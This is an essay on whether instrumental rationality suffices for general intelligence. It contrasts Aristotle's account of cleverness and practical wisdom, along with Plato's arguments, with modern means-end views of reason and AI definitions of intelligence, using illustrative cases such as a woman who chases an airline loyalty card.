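# Whether instrumental rationality suffices for general intelligence: classical and modern accounts of practical reason

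## What does it mean to ask whether instrumental rationality is enough?

Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing suitable means to ends one already has, whatever those ends are. Almost everyone agrees that people need it, but philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether reasoning well about what to do takes anything more, such as the ability to tell a good end from a bad one. The argument now also interests people who build and study artificial intelligence, because much of that field defines intelligence as success in reaching goals and treats the goals as given.

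Nadia holds the top tier of an airline's loyalty programme and wants to keep it. Every autumn she works out how many points she is short and buys the cheapest set of flights that will make up the difference, usually flying out on a Saturday and home on the Sunday without leaving the destination airport. She knows the fare rules better than the airline's phone staff. The airline rewrites the scheme most years, but she always has a new plan within a week and has never missed the threshold. She does not much like flying, and she knows that the lounges and upgrades are worth far less to her than the flights cost, because she takes only two real trips a year. She just wants to have the card. Last year she spent most of her savings on the flights and missed her father's seventieth birthday weekend to take them. She was sorry about the birthday, but she wanted the card more.

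Nadia's planning is faultless, and so are her beliefs about what the card will bring her. Most people who know her would still call her foolish. It is hard to say whether they are criticising her reasoning or only reporting that they would not want what she wants. If they are criticising her reasoning, we also need to explain what a better reasoner would have that she lacks.

### The basic terms

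Practical reason is reasoning about what to do, as opposed to what is the case. Nadia is reasoning about what is the case when she finds out that a connecting flight earns double points, and she is reasoning practically when she decides to buy the ticket. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, by R. Jay Wallace and Benjamin Kiesewetter, such reasoning is practical both because it is about action and because it leads to action, since people who work out what to do are often moved to do it.

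A person is usually defined as instrumentally rational insofar as she takes suitable means to her ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) also adopts this definition. Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, an entry for a different encyclopedia, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for him to stop buying cigarettes and to spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing about it.

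Way notes that many philosophers now take the relevant ends to be the things a person intends, not everything she would like. Someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see the last showing of a film can't do both. Wanting both is not irrational, though intending both would be. Way also notes that a "suitable" means is not always the most efficient one. Flying may be the most efficient way to get from London to Paris, but a slower route may be more sensible if it lets the traveler visit friends. Instrumental rationality therefore already includes some weighing of ends against each other, and its defenders can fairly cite that weighing in its favor.

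A final end, which writers on AI usually call a final goal, is something a person pursues for its own sake. An instrumental end is something she pursues for the sake of a further end. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, gives the example of a two-mile run. If he runs just to be out running, the run is a final end. If he runs to be healthy, it is an instrumental end. The run can also be both at once. Nadia's flights are instrumental ends and her loyalty card is a final end. Her case is odd partly because people normally want a loyalty card for what it gets them.

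Calling an end final describes how someone pursues it, without implying that it is good. Schmidtz defines ends as things people do pursue, leaving open whether they ought to. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing whether people value a thing for its own sake or as a means with whether its value lies in the thing itself or comes from something outside it. The card could be a final end of Nadia's even if whatever worth it has comes entirely from her caring about it.

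Means also come in two kinds. A causal means brings the end about, as flicking a switch lights a room. A constitutive means serves the end by being part of it, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. Schmidtz's run is also a constitutive means if what he wants is some aerobic exercise, because the run is the exercise. Something can be both a constitutive means and a final end. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, reads Aristotle's account of happiness (*eudaimonia*, the best life for a human being) in this way. On his reading, the main ingredients of a happy life are for the sake of happiness because they make it up, and people also pursue them for themselves.

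The distinction between causal and constitutive means matters a good deal here. Someone who picks a switch to flick already knows what a lit room is. Someone who wants exercise has to settle on a form of it before he can act, and Schmidtz imagines him comparing the run with a stationary bicycle by asking which is easier on the knees, which takes less time, and whether the noise will bother the neighbours. Those are fairly ordinary questions, but when the end is "a good career" or "a good life", choosing the parts begins to look like deciding what the end is. Either this counts as means-end reasoning, which can then do far more than it does in Nadia's spreadsheets, or people reason about their ends all the time.

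### Sufficient for what?

The word "suffices" runs together three questions, and writers on the subject do not always say which of them they are answering.

The capacity question is whether a system that reasons only in the service of fixed ends could do every cognitive task a human can. General intelligence here means cognitive ability across all or nearly all the domains in which humans can think. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, contrast it with what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to a given goal without reflecting on that goal. A version of Nadia who could not doubt the card could presumably still learn Portuguese, read a contract or prove a theorem, if doing so got her points. The harder tasks are those that include working out what the task is for. In Müller and Cannon's example, an adult playing chess with a young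 child sees that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and lets the child win. A defender of instrumental reason can reply that the adult wanted a happy child from the start and that the chess was a means to it. Much of the capacity question depends on whether that reply works every time, or whether the defender has to invent a new background end whenever somebody rethinks a goal.

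Having fixed ends does not by itself stop a system from reasoning about ends. An adviser whose single fixed end was to give good advice would spend its time weighing other people's goals. But if that end really were fixed, the adviser could not reconsider it.

The concept question is whether intelligence is correctly defined as skill in reaching given ends. Definitions of this kind are common in AI, and Gignac and Szodorai (2024) favour one for psychology too in *Defining intelligence*. On their definition, human intelligence is a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal by perceptual and cognitive processes. They prefer this to a well-known definition from a 1997 editorial endorsed by 52 professors, which lists abilities such as reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and quick learning but does not mention goals. They object that it gives examples of intelligence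 without explaining what the examples have in common. Nadia does well on either definition, because she plans and learns quickly and has a new problem to solve whenever the airline changes its scheme. She would not score lower on either for pursuing a card that is not worth having.

This definition may leave out something people mean when they call a person intelligent. But researchers choose definitions for a purpose, and Gignac and Szodorai want one that supports tests with agreed right answers. It would be hard to write such a test for the worth of a final end. A definition can work well for measurement without showing what a mind needs in order to do everything humans do.

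The norm question is whether an agent that pursues its ends flawlessly is thereby fully rational. "Rational" can mean either that an agent's attitudes cohere or that the agent responds correctly to what it has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality separates these senses with the case of a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button is necessary and sufficient for doing so. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes cohere, but this doesn't settle whether he has reason to press it, or ought to. A desire-based theory, which derives what people ought to do from their strongest desires taken as a whole, implies that he ought to press it, while a value-based theory, which derives it from what is of independent value, presumably implies that he ought not to.

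Nadia is coherent, at least on the facts given so far. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* illustrates incoherence with someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. If full rationality is only coherence, then Nadia is fully rational, but if it also requires some responsiveness to what is worth wanting, she may well not be.

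The norm question has drawn most of the philosophical attention because of its implications for morality. As Way puts the worry, if practical rationality is only instrumental rationality, then it is rational to be moral only when being moral is a good means to one's ends, and it seems easy to imagine cases where it is not. Some philosophers accept this consequence. Candace Vogler holds that the only reasons nobody can opt out of are those that mark a step towards completing an action, or a part of the whole action, and that all others vary from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* explains that, on her view, a person can therefore be "reasonably vicious", which is also the title of her book.

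The answers to the three questions can differ. An engineer could answer yes to the concept question, because she holds that intelligence is skill in reaching goals, and yes to the capacity question, because she holds that a system with fixed goals could in principle do any cognitive task. She could still answer no to the norm question, because she thinks that Nadia, though brilliant, is being unreasonable. A philosopher like Vogler could answer yes to the norm question, finding no fault in Nadia's reason, but no to the capacity question, doubting that a mind unable to question any of its ends would be much good at ordinary human work, such as helping a friend who has started chasing a card of her own.

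Evidence on one question therefore does not count as evidence on another without further argument. A machine that matched people on every test would be strong evidence for answering yes to the capacity question, provided its ends really were fixed, but it would not help Nadia's friends settle theirs.

### Thinking about an end, judging it, and being moved

Suppose Nadia does think about the card. She might notice that she first got it when her job sent her abroad every week, and that she still wanted it after the job changed. She might predict how she would feel in the first month without it. In each case she is thinking about an end, and her reasoning is about matters of fact. A biographer could reason about Nadia's ends in the same way without sharing any of them.

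She could judge the end in two ways. She might find that the card gets in the way of things she cares about more. That is false in the case as described, but it could have been true, and the modern tradition readily allows this sort of criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on practical reason gives the example of someone whose desire for leisure would frustrate a professional success that matters more to him. Or she might conclude that the card is not worth having even for a person who wants it above everything else. The two sides mainly dispute whether anyone can reach this second kind of verdict through reason, and it is easy to mistake an example of the first kind for proof that the second is possible.

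Being moved by a judgement is different from making it. Nadia is moved by hers if she cancels the December flights. People often fail to act on their judgements, as when they read a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to the conference paper. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. Way describes a man who decides, against his better judgement, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife, and who still seems to be under some rational pressure to take the means to it. A person can therefore be skilled at pursuing an end that they themselves condemn. If Nadia came to believe that she ought to give up the card but booked the flights anyway, she would be incoherent, even though she planned as well as ever.

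How far someone can judge an end good or bad without being moved by that judgement depends on what such judgements are. Expressivists hold that to judge that one ought to do something is to express a plan, desire or similar attitude. This explains why the judgement moves people, but makes akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, hard to explain. Realists, who hold that there are facts about what people have reason to do, can explain akrasia more easily but have trouble explaining why the judgement moves people. Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be morally required brings with it some motivation, or a reason, to do it. If it always brings motivation, any agent that clearly saw its end was monstrous would feel at least a weak pull to stop.

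These differences bear on the three questions in different ways. A system that could judge ends but never be motivated by its judgments might lose no cognitive ability, since it would reach the same judgments as anyone else, but it would be a much weaker candidate for full rationality. Müller and Cannon list four ways in which an intelligent agent might keep a goal: it cannot reflect on its goals, it can but does not, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but does not act on the revision. They reply, correctly, that humans do sometimes reflect, revise and act accordingly. This shows that general intelligence is compatible with all of these steps, but not that it requires them. An opponent would need to show that it does in order to refute Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

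People also don't always use the abilities they have. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as a maximum capacity because people who do well on tests may not apply themselves in daily life. They put the correlation between overall intelligence and typical intellectual engagement at only about 0.45. Nadia may be able to judge her card but never have got round to it. If so, her friends are complaining about neglect, and their complaint is weak evidence about her ability.

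### Two traditions, neither of them uniform

Aristotle, Plato, the Stoics and Aquinas broadly share the classical view that practical reason is complete only when it serves a good end. On this view, Nadia has what Aristotle called cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, but lacks practical wisdom, excellence in deliberating about how to live well.

On the modern view, reason takes ends as given and finds means to them. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1954, in a passage that Schmidtz uses as his epigraph, that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". Decision theory and much AI research accordingly measure rationality or intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals.

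The labels are convenient but somewhat misleading. Hardie, in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that Aristotle himself runs together two conceptions of the final end, one of which is an inclusive end that takes in a person's various desires and interests. Among modern philosophers, Immanuel Kant thought that reason issues commands that hold whatever a person's ends are, and many recent philosophers believe there are objective reasons for having some ends and not others. David Hume, whom textbooks treat as the founder of the modern view, may not have believed in practical reason at all. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites two twentieth-century philosophers, Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams, for the view, nearly the reverse of Russell's, that working out means is theoretical reasoning and only reasoning about ends is practical.

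## What does Aristotle think cleverness lacks?

Aristotle thinks that nobody can be practically wise without skill in finding means, but he would object that a person like Nadia uses her skill for the wrong end. He would also say that because her end is wrong, she does not deliberate well, even though every calculation she makes is correct. His reasons take up much of Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. That book is also part of his *Eudemian Ethics*, which covers more or less the same ground, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*.

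### The order of ends

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* begins with the remark that every art, inquiry and action seems to aim at some good. These aims form an order. A saddler makes a bridle so that someone can ride, and cavalrymen ride so that the general can win the battle. Aristotle ranks one end above another when people pursue the second for the sake of the first. A saddler who kept refining a bridle that no horse could wear would have lost track of what bridles are for, and anyone who understood riding could tell him so.

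Nobody can correct Nadia in that way if the card is the highest end she has. Aristotle thinks she also wants something higher. He argues that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would never stop and desire would be "empty and vain". So people must want something for its own sake. If there is one such end, and they want everything else for its sake, it is the chief good. Knowing what it is would help them live better, as archers shoot better when they can see the mark.

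The argument about the endless series shows only that each chain of purposes stops somewhere, and the chains could stop in different places. A man might garden and play the cello, each for its own sake, with no further end. Aristotle states the claim about a single end conditionally, so he may not have made the mistake of inferring that all the chains stop in the same place. He then identifies the chief good with happiness, and he says that the end of politics, the art he puts in charge of the others, must include their ends. If happiness likewise includes gardening and playing the cello as parts, as Ackrill reads him, then it is easy to believe that everyone has it as an end. But an end that broad gives little guidance about whether a loyalty card belongs in it.

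In I.7 Aristotle tries to explain what happiness is by asking what the function of a human being is. He thinks that anything with a function does well by performing it well. A good flautist plays well, and a good chair, in an example from the textbook unit *How One Should Live*, supports the sitter without collapsing. Human beings share growth with plants and perception with other animals, so Aristotle identifies the human function as activity that involves reason, and concludes that the human good is to perform this activity well over a complete life. Critics often object that what sets a species apart need not be good for its members. But even if we accept the argument, it does not yet show that Nadia falls short, since she uses her reason constantly and, by one standard, very well. Aristotle still needs a standard of good practical reasoning that applies to ends as well as means.

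### Choice, making and acting

In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.2, Aristotle defines choice (*prohairesis*), the decision that comes out of deliberation, as deliberate desire. People affirm or deny when they think, and pursue or avoid when they desire. A choice is good only if the reasoning is true, the desire is right, and the desire pursues what the reasoning affirms. The function of theoretical thinking is to reach truth, while that of practical thinking is to reach "truth in agreement with right desire". Aristotle adds that intellect by itself moves nothing, and that only thinking for the sake of an end moves anyone to act. He therefore describes choice as either reason that desires or desire that reasons.

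In *Human Life, Action and Ethics*, the philosopher Anscombe reads Aristotle as holding that nobody decides anything without both thought and some ethical disposition. This applies even in a workshop, because the maker wants the product for some further purpose and, in the end, wants to do well. She also notes that practical thinking can be bad partly because it is false, which raises the question of what sort of falsehood is special to practical thinking.

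Suppose a man wants to humiliate his brother at a wedding and correctly works out that a toast about the brother's bankruptcy will do it. Aristotle can accept that the man has a true belief and a nasty desire. A modern reader may see no reason to call the thinking itself defective, but Aristotle considers it a failure of practical thinking, because the man was thinking in order to settle what to do and settled on something he should not do. In much the same way, a valid argument from a false premise fails as an attempt to find the truth.

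In VI.4–5 Aristotle separates acting from making. A builder aims at a house, which exists apart from the building, and people can judge the house without asking why he built it. Action has no separate product like this, because "good action itself is its end". Actions do have results, and someone who repays a loan wants the lender to have the money. But the lender would also have the money if the borrower had accidentally dropped it on his doorstep, and that would not have been a good action. The same work can be both making and acting, as when a carpenter builds a ramp for a neighbour who uses a wheelchair. The ramp is good if the slope is right and the boards hold, but whether the carpenter has acted well depends on why he built it and what else he should have been doing that day.

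This helps explain why Aristotle says that in art, a person who goes wrong on purpose is better than one who can't help it, while in practical wisdom, the person who does so on purpose is worse. A piano teacher who plays a wrong note so that a pupil can hear it is a better pianist than the pupil who can't avoid it. But someone who lets a friend down on purpose is a worse friend than someone who does it by mistake. An art is an ability that a person can use for opposite purposes. A doctor who knows which doses cure also knows which doses kill, and her medical knowledge doesn't determine which she will want to do. Practical wisdom includes wanting the right thing, so a person can't both have it and use it for a bad purpose.

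Aristotle adds that people can forget a state that consists only of reasoning, but cannot forget practical wisdom. Nadia might well forget the fare rules if she stopped flying for a few years. But it would be strange to say that someone used to know cruelty was bad and then forgot.

### The bad man who calculates correctly

In VI.9 Aristotle argues that deliberating well is a kind of correctness in thinking. It is not knowledge, because people do not inquire into what they already know, and it is not skill in guessing, because guessing is quick and involves no reasoning, whereas people should deliberate slowly and then act fast. But a bad man who is clever, or a weak-willed one, can calculate correctly, get exactly what he set out to get, and so get himself "a great evil". Aristotle says that to have deliberated well is a good thing, so it must require more than calculating correctly.

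Reaching the right act is also not enough for good deliberation. If a man refuses a third glass of wine before driving home because he wrongly believes the wine has gone off, he does the right thing, but Aristotle would not say he deliberated well. Nor would he say so of someone who reaches the right act but takes too long. He does allow that people can deliberate well in a limited sense, with reference to a particular end. Nadia deliberates well about the card in this sense, so Aristotle can agree with nearly everything an admirer of her planning would say, except that she deliberates well without qualification.

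Aristotle denies that the clever bad man deliberates well, on the premise that deliberating well is a good thing. One could object that a good memory is also a good thing, yet it is still a good memory when its owner uses it to nurse a grudge. Good deliberation might likewise be useful in general and sometimes harmful. To answer this, Aristotle has to say that deliberating differs from remembering because it is the activity of settling what to do, and therefore goes wrong whenever it settles on the wrong thing. He makes this claim about practical thinking in VI.2. The example of the clever bad man illustrates the claim very well but adds no separate argument for it.

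The weak-willed man and the wicked man also fail in different ways, although Aristotle mentions them together. Price (2016) argues that deliberation can serve a goal that conflicts with a person's own idea of acting well, but that the ultimate end of choice is always happiness. A weak-willed man who believes he should not have an affair may deliberate carefully about how to have one, but he acts against his choice. A wicked man who thinks affairs are part of the good life could make an identical plan, but he acts from choice. Nadia resembles the wicked man only in that she never thought she ought to have gone to her father's birthday, though she was sorry to miss it.

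### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Nadia's skill is what Aristotle calls cleverness (*deinotes*) in VI.12. People praise it when its goal is noble, but it is "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing.

*Deinotes*, the Greek word for cleverness, was not a compliment. *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, an article from the *Journal of the History of Philosophy*, quotes a defendant who asks his judges to attribute anything he says well to truthfulness rather than *deinotes*. The article translates the word as "cunning" and argues that Aristotle means an ability to carry out decisions, which goes beyond working out a plan. In its main example, a woman decides to offer money to her brother, who is out of work and too proud to ask. Her decision leaves open nearly everything about how to do it, and someone else could make the same decision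 and carry it out badly. She goes to his house, sees how he reacts when she first mentions the subject, and realises that it would be better to ask him out to lunch.

Natural goodness is not enough for practical wisdom. Aristotle says in VI.13 that children and animals can be brave or generous by nature, but that without reason these qualities do harm, as a powerful body that cannot see falls heavily. Practical wisdom also takes years to acquire. He observes that young people can be mathematicians, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, because it depends on particular facts that people learn from experience. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not that chicken is light, will not make anyone healthy. Great learning is not enough either. People call Thales and Anaxagoras wise, but not practically wise, because they know difficult and admirable things but are ignorant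 of their own advantage.

### Can a bad person be practically wise?

Aristotle's answer is no, and he argues for it with what later writers call the practical syllogism. This is a piece of reasoning that starts from an end, adds a fact about the situation, and concludes in an action. A man thinks that it is best to keep a frightened friend company, remembers that the hospital sends visitors home at eight, and leaves work early. The argument in VI.12, filled out from the earlier chapters, runs like this:

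1. Practical wisdom is excellence in deliberating about how to live well as a whole.
2. Such deliberation starts from a premise about the end, to the effect that what is best is of such and such a nature.
3. Whoever starts from a false premise about what is best does not deliberate excellently, however good the rest of the reasoning is.
4. The true premise is evident only to a good person, because vice distorts people's view of the starting points of action.
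5. Therefore nobody can be practically wise without being good.

Aristotle offers some support for the opening definition by appealing to whom people actually call wise. They credit Pericles, the Athenian statesman, with practical wisdom because he could see what was good for himself and for people in general. They would not say the same of a man who was only good at making money. The term therefore probably picks out something people recognise and value. If Aristotle had simply reserved it for people with good ends, bad people would lack practical wisdom by definition, and a clever bad person would have no reason to mind.

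Some people will not accept that a premise about what is best can be true or false. If it can't be, nobody starts from a false premise, and the third step fails. Aristotle does not answer this objection in Book VI. He relies on the function argument of Book I, or on his readers' agreement that some lives go better than others.

It is also doubtful that people reason from a premise about what is best, since hardly anyone states one. *Wish, Deliberation, and Action*, a study of Aristotle's moral psychology, argues that practically wise people know the end through settled dispositions towards specific things and concerns, and don't need a comprehensive theory of the good life that they could put into words. On that reading, an observer supplies the premise afterwards to explain why the man left work early. This makes the fourth step easier to believe, because good character consists largely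 of settled dispositions of the right kind. But it also makes it harder to see why someone without them has made a mistake rather than having different concerns.

The fourth step is the most contestable. Aristotle supports it by observing in VI.5 that pleasure and pain do not spoil people's judgement about the angles of a triangle but do spoil their judgement about what to do. This seems right, since a heavy gambler can still calculate odds correctly long after he has stopped seeing the rent as a reason to go home. But the observation shows only that vice tends to distort practical judgement, which is a much weaker claim than that only good people see clearly. Plenty of people are neither good nor vicious, and Aristotle himself says in Book VII that the weak-willed person still has the starting point that vice destroys. In response, *Reason in Action in Aristotle* concludes that the good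 person must grasp the end in a special way, holding to it steadily and letting it guide every detail of what she does. This saves the fourth step, but the special grasp now sounds much like good character itself.

A bad person who sees the truth and does not care would be an even harder case. Suppose a recent widow asks her financial adviser whether to sell her house and move near her son. The adviser listens carefully and sees that she is lonely, that the son is unreliable, and that her friends on the street matter more to her than she has noticed. He knows she should stay, but he tells her to sell because he earns a commission on the investment. He feels no conflict about it, then or later.

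One answer is that the adviser does not really see the situation. Aristotle says that the young repeat the proper language about practical matters without conviction, and the adviser may have picked up the right words in a similar way. The best-known modern version of this idea is in McDowell's *Virtue and Reason*, which treats virtue as a sensitivity to what situations require of people, and this sensitivity as a kind of knowledge. In McDowell's view, someone unmoved by the widow's loneliness does not see her situation as a kind person does.

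The adviser could predict what a kind person would say about each new client, so it is unclear what he is missing. If the only sign of his blindness is that he is unmoved, the answer is circular. It does have some independent support, since people who don't care about others usually don't look at them closely, and so miss a great deal. But the adviser's commission gives him a reason to look closely.

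Aristotle has a better answer in VI.10, where he distinguishes practical wisdom from understanding. Understanding is the ability to judge soundly about practical matters, often about what other people say. Practical wisdom also "issues commands", because its end is what we ought to do. The adviser has understanding, but his accurate judgement of what the widow should do does not direct his own actions. He is therefore still not practically wise, but this conclusion no longer depends on his being ignorant of anything. He may know everything about the case that a good person would know, and lack only the right desire. So the argument gives Aristotle a plausible account of what complete practical excellence includes, but it does not show that bad people cannot tell what is good. Nor does it rule out a mind that judges as accurately as anyone which ends are good, yet pursues others.

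Aristotle asks why a person needs practical wisdom if he can get the right conclusions from somebody else. After all, most of us want to be healthy, but we consult a doctor instead of studying medicine. He answers that people who do what is just only because the law orders it are not yet just. To be good, they have to choose just acts for their own sake. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* compares health to a hole-in-one and acting well to speaking Spanish. A beginner with a terrible swing can make a hole-in-one by luck, and it counts as much as a champion's. But someone who perfectly imitates the sounds of a Spanish speaker is not speaking Spanish, because the sounds do not express any knowledge of the language. The comparison is persuasive partly because mimics soon fail when somebody answers them. If one never failed, we would start to think that he spoke the language.

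### Where does the right end come from?

The discussion so far doesn't settle whether good people owe their ends to reasoning or to upbringing. Aristotle makes remarks that support each answer, and scholars have argued over them since the nineteenth century.

In several passages Aristotle seems to deny that reason sets our ends. In III.3 he says that people do not deliberate about ends but about the things toward them. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. In VI.12 he says that virtue makes the aim right and practical wisdom makes the means right, and he repeats the division at the end of VI.13. In II.4 he says that knowledge counts for little or nothing in having the virtues, compared with repeatedly doing just and temperate things.

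But in VI.9 he describes good deliberation as correctness about what conduces to the end "of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension". If "of which" refers to the end, then practical wisdom grasps the end. The Greek also allows it to refer to what conduces to the end. Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, prefers this second reading because the first would clash with what Aristotle says in VI.12. He still thinks that reason discerns good ends, but he puts more weight on I.13, where Aristotle says that reason urges people towards what is best and that the desiring part of the soul should obey it. He also cites VI.13, where Aristotle says that full virtue involves right reason and does not merely agree with it. A man who eats moderately just because he has come to enjoy it agrees with right reason. On Hämäläinen's account, he would have to eat moderately because that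 is part of living well to be fully virtuous.

The view that reason discerns the end goes back at least to Aspasius, a second-century commentator on the *Ethics*. Julius Walter challenged it in 1874, but his alternative had almost no defenders when Jessica Moss revived it in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011). She reads the sentence in VI.12 literally, as saying that trained character sets the goal and practical wisdom works out how to reach it. As Hämäläinen reports her argument, the goal first appears to a person through *phantasia*, or imagination, which does not belong to the rational part of the soul. Someone who has often enjoyed acting generously comes to picture generous acts as pleasant, and so wants to do more of them. Reason labels the picture "good" and makes it available for deliberation. Hämäläinen objects that *phantasia* does not belong wholly to either the rational or the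 non-rational part. He also thinks that Moss's reading commits Aristotle to an incoherent view of moral responsibility.

Terence Irwin and McDowell are among the many readers who give reason a larger role in setting the goal. Irwin questions whether virtue of character is non-rational. If being virtuous already involves reasoning, then the claim that "virtue makes the goal right" still allows reason to make it right. McDowell can say something similar, since he takes virtue to be a way of knowing what a situation requires. Even so, *Reason in Action in Aristotle* lists both among the interpreters who admit that the sentence in VI.12 is a problem for their reading.

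The article argues that they concede too much. A few lines after that sentence, Aristotle says in similar words that virtue makes the choice right. Yet he also says, in VI.13, that a right choice requires practical wisdom as well as virtue. So when he credits virtue with making something right, he need not mean that virtue does it alone. This is a good reason not to rest Moss's case on one sentence, but it doesn't explain away III.3.

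In the best-known treatment of III.3, *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) points out that "the things toward the end" can include constituents of the end as well as causal means to it. Sorabji (1980), in *Aristotle on the Role of Intellect in Virtue*, supports this reading by noting that the Greek preposition *pros* need only mean that something is related to a goal, and that Aristotle distinguishes in III.3 between the means of doing a thing and the manner of doing it. Russell (2014), in *Phronesis and the Virtues*, divides deliberation into three parts. A person begins with an indefinite end, makes it definite for the case at hand, and then looks for effective means. Modern philosophers call the second part specification.

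A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. But if her patient is ninety-one, has cancer and wants to be at home for the summer, she has to work out what healing would amount to. It might mean another operation, or controlling the pain and arranging a hospital bed at home. On Wiggins's reading, this is deliberation about things toward an end, and it is also how she finds out what she is trying to do. His reading also helps explain Aristotle's remark that choices reveal character better than actions do. If a choice expresses a person's idea of living well, a bad man's choices show what he has got wrong about it.

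Crifasi (1998) argues in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?* that Wiggins's proposal has a drawback. If the virtues are parts of the ultimate end, there is no higher end to rank them by, so only a person's appreciation of the particular situation can settle conflicts between them. Crifasi offers an alternative that avoids this without bringing in universal rules and still gives such appreciation an important role. Readers who think that honesty and kindness sometimes conflict with nothing above them to decide the case may not see Wiggins's result as a drawback.

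Moss can accept Wiggins's point about constituents. The doctor's general concern for her patients could have come from her upbringing, while reason worked out what that concern demands in this case. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* itself describes setting such definite aims as a joint task of virtue and reason. Once both sides accept this, they disagree mainly about the general concern. Moss treats it as a trained liking that reason takes over and works with, while Irwin and McDowell treat it as already an exercise of reason, or a kind of knowledge. Wiggins's reading does not settle this disagreement, because specification has to start from an end the person already has.

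If Moss is right, Aristotle is closer to Hume, who held that reason serves the passions, than the usual contrast suggests. On her reading, both think that something other than reason gives people their ends, and that reason finds ways to reach them. But Aristotle also thinks that some ends are right and others wrong, and that good training leads people to the right ones. Moss does not think he makes reason simply a slave to desire. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* rejects the comparison with Hume. It argues that Hume and his opponents both assume that reason affects the world only through beliefs and desires, while Aristotle counts a clockmaker's repair of a watch as itself an exercise of reason.

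Moss's account also faces a difficulty. If character supplies the end, practical wisdom may seem to be only cleverness in a good person, yet Aristotle calls it a virtue of the reasoning part of the soul. She can reply that the reasoning itself differs. A good person starts from a true premise about what is best and can reach true conclusions about how to live, while a clever bad person reasons just as validly from a false premise.

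Nadia is therefore not practically wise on either reading, but the readings differ on what would have helped her. On Moss's reading, she needed a different upbringing, in which she came to enjoy better things than holding a card. On Irwin's or McDowell's, she has missed something about her own life through a failure of reason, and her friends are criticising her reasoning when they call her foolish.

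## How do Plato, the Stoics and Aquinas tie reason to the good?

Plato would tell Nadia's friends that they are criticising her reasoning, because he thinks anyone who chases worthless things is mistaken about what she wants. The Stoics and Thomas Aquinas also hold that a person can plan faultlessly and still reason badly, but they explain the fault differently.

### Plato on the tyrant and the clever wicked man

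In Plato's *Gorgias*, a young teacher of rhetoric called Polus tells Socrates that orators are as powerful as tyrants, since they can kill, banish or rob anyone they like. Socrates answers that orators and tyrants have hardly any power at all. They do whatever seems best to them, he says, but almost nothing that they want. Polus finds this outrageous, so Socrates defends it in steps (466–468):

1. When people do one thing for the sake of another, what they want is the other thing. A patient who drinks a bitter medicine wants health, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wants money.
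2. Acts such as walking, sailing, killing and banishing are neither good nor bad in themselves, and people do them for the sake of some good.
3. So a tyrant who kills a rival does it because he thinks he will be better off.
4. If he will in fact be worse off, he has done what seemed best to him but not what he wanted.
5. Power is supposed to be good for whoever has it, so a man who does what seems best to him without knowing what is best does not have much of it.

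Socrates overstates the opening step, since a patient who drinks her medicine surely wants to drink it, if only because she wants to be well. He more or less corrects this himself when he says that people want to do such things if they are beneficial and not if they are harmful. A bigger problem is that "want" is ambiguous. Suppose a thirsty man reaches for a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. He wants what is in the glass in the sense that he is reaching for it, but in another sense he doesn't, since he would be grateful to anyone who stopped him. Socrates means that the tyrant doesn't want the murder in this second sense. This is an ordinary way to talk, but it fits the tyrant only if the murder really is bad for him and he wants what is really good for him.

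Later in the dialogue, Plato has Socrates argue that the murder is bad for the tyrant because doing wrong harms a person more than suffering it. Plato's best support for the claim about what the tyrant wants is in the *Republic* (505d–e), where he says that many people would settle for what merely seems just, but nobody settles for what merely seems good. A man may be content with a reputation for fairness, for example, but not with a pension that only looks sound. Plato concludes that every soul pursues the good and does everything for its sake, though it has only a vague idea of what the good is.

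The remark is right about pensions. It suggests that when people want something because they think it good, they want that opinion to be true. It doesn't show that people want everything because they think it good. Nadia already knows that the card's benefits are worth less than the flights, and she wants the card anyway, so Plato has to say that she sees some further good in having it.

The argument about the tyrant has much the same form as ordinary means-end reasoning. The tyrant already has an end, his own good, and he has chosen a poor means to it. People who think reason only serves given ends can accept that form. They would doubt that everyone has this end, or that a man who knew exactly what the killing would lead to and how he would feel about it could still be wrong about what his own good consists in.

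In Plato's *Euthydemus*, Socrates asks what makes a person's assets worth having (280–281). Food does no good to someone who doesn't eat it, and tools and wood do no good to a carpenter who doesn't use them. People must also use their assets rightly, because using them wrongly does more harm than leaving them alone. Carpenters use wood rightly because they know carpentry, and Socrates infers that people need knowledge to use wealth, health and beauty rightly too. A man with no sense would be better off poor, weak, slow and idle, since he would do less and so make fewer mistakes. Socrates concludes that assets guided by ignorance are greater evils than their opposites, because they are "more capable of ministering to their evil guide". Nadia's talent for fare rules looks like an asset of this kind, since a lazier woman with the same wish would have lost the card in the first year and kept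 her savings.

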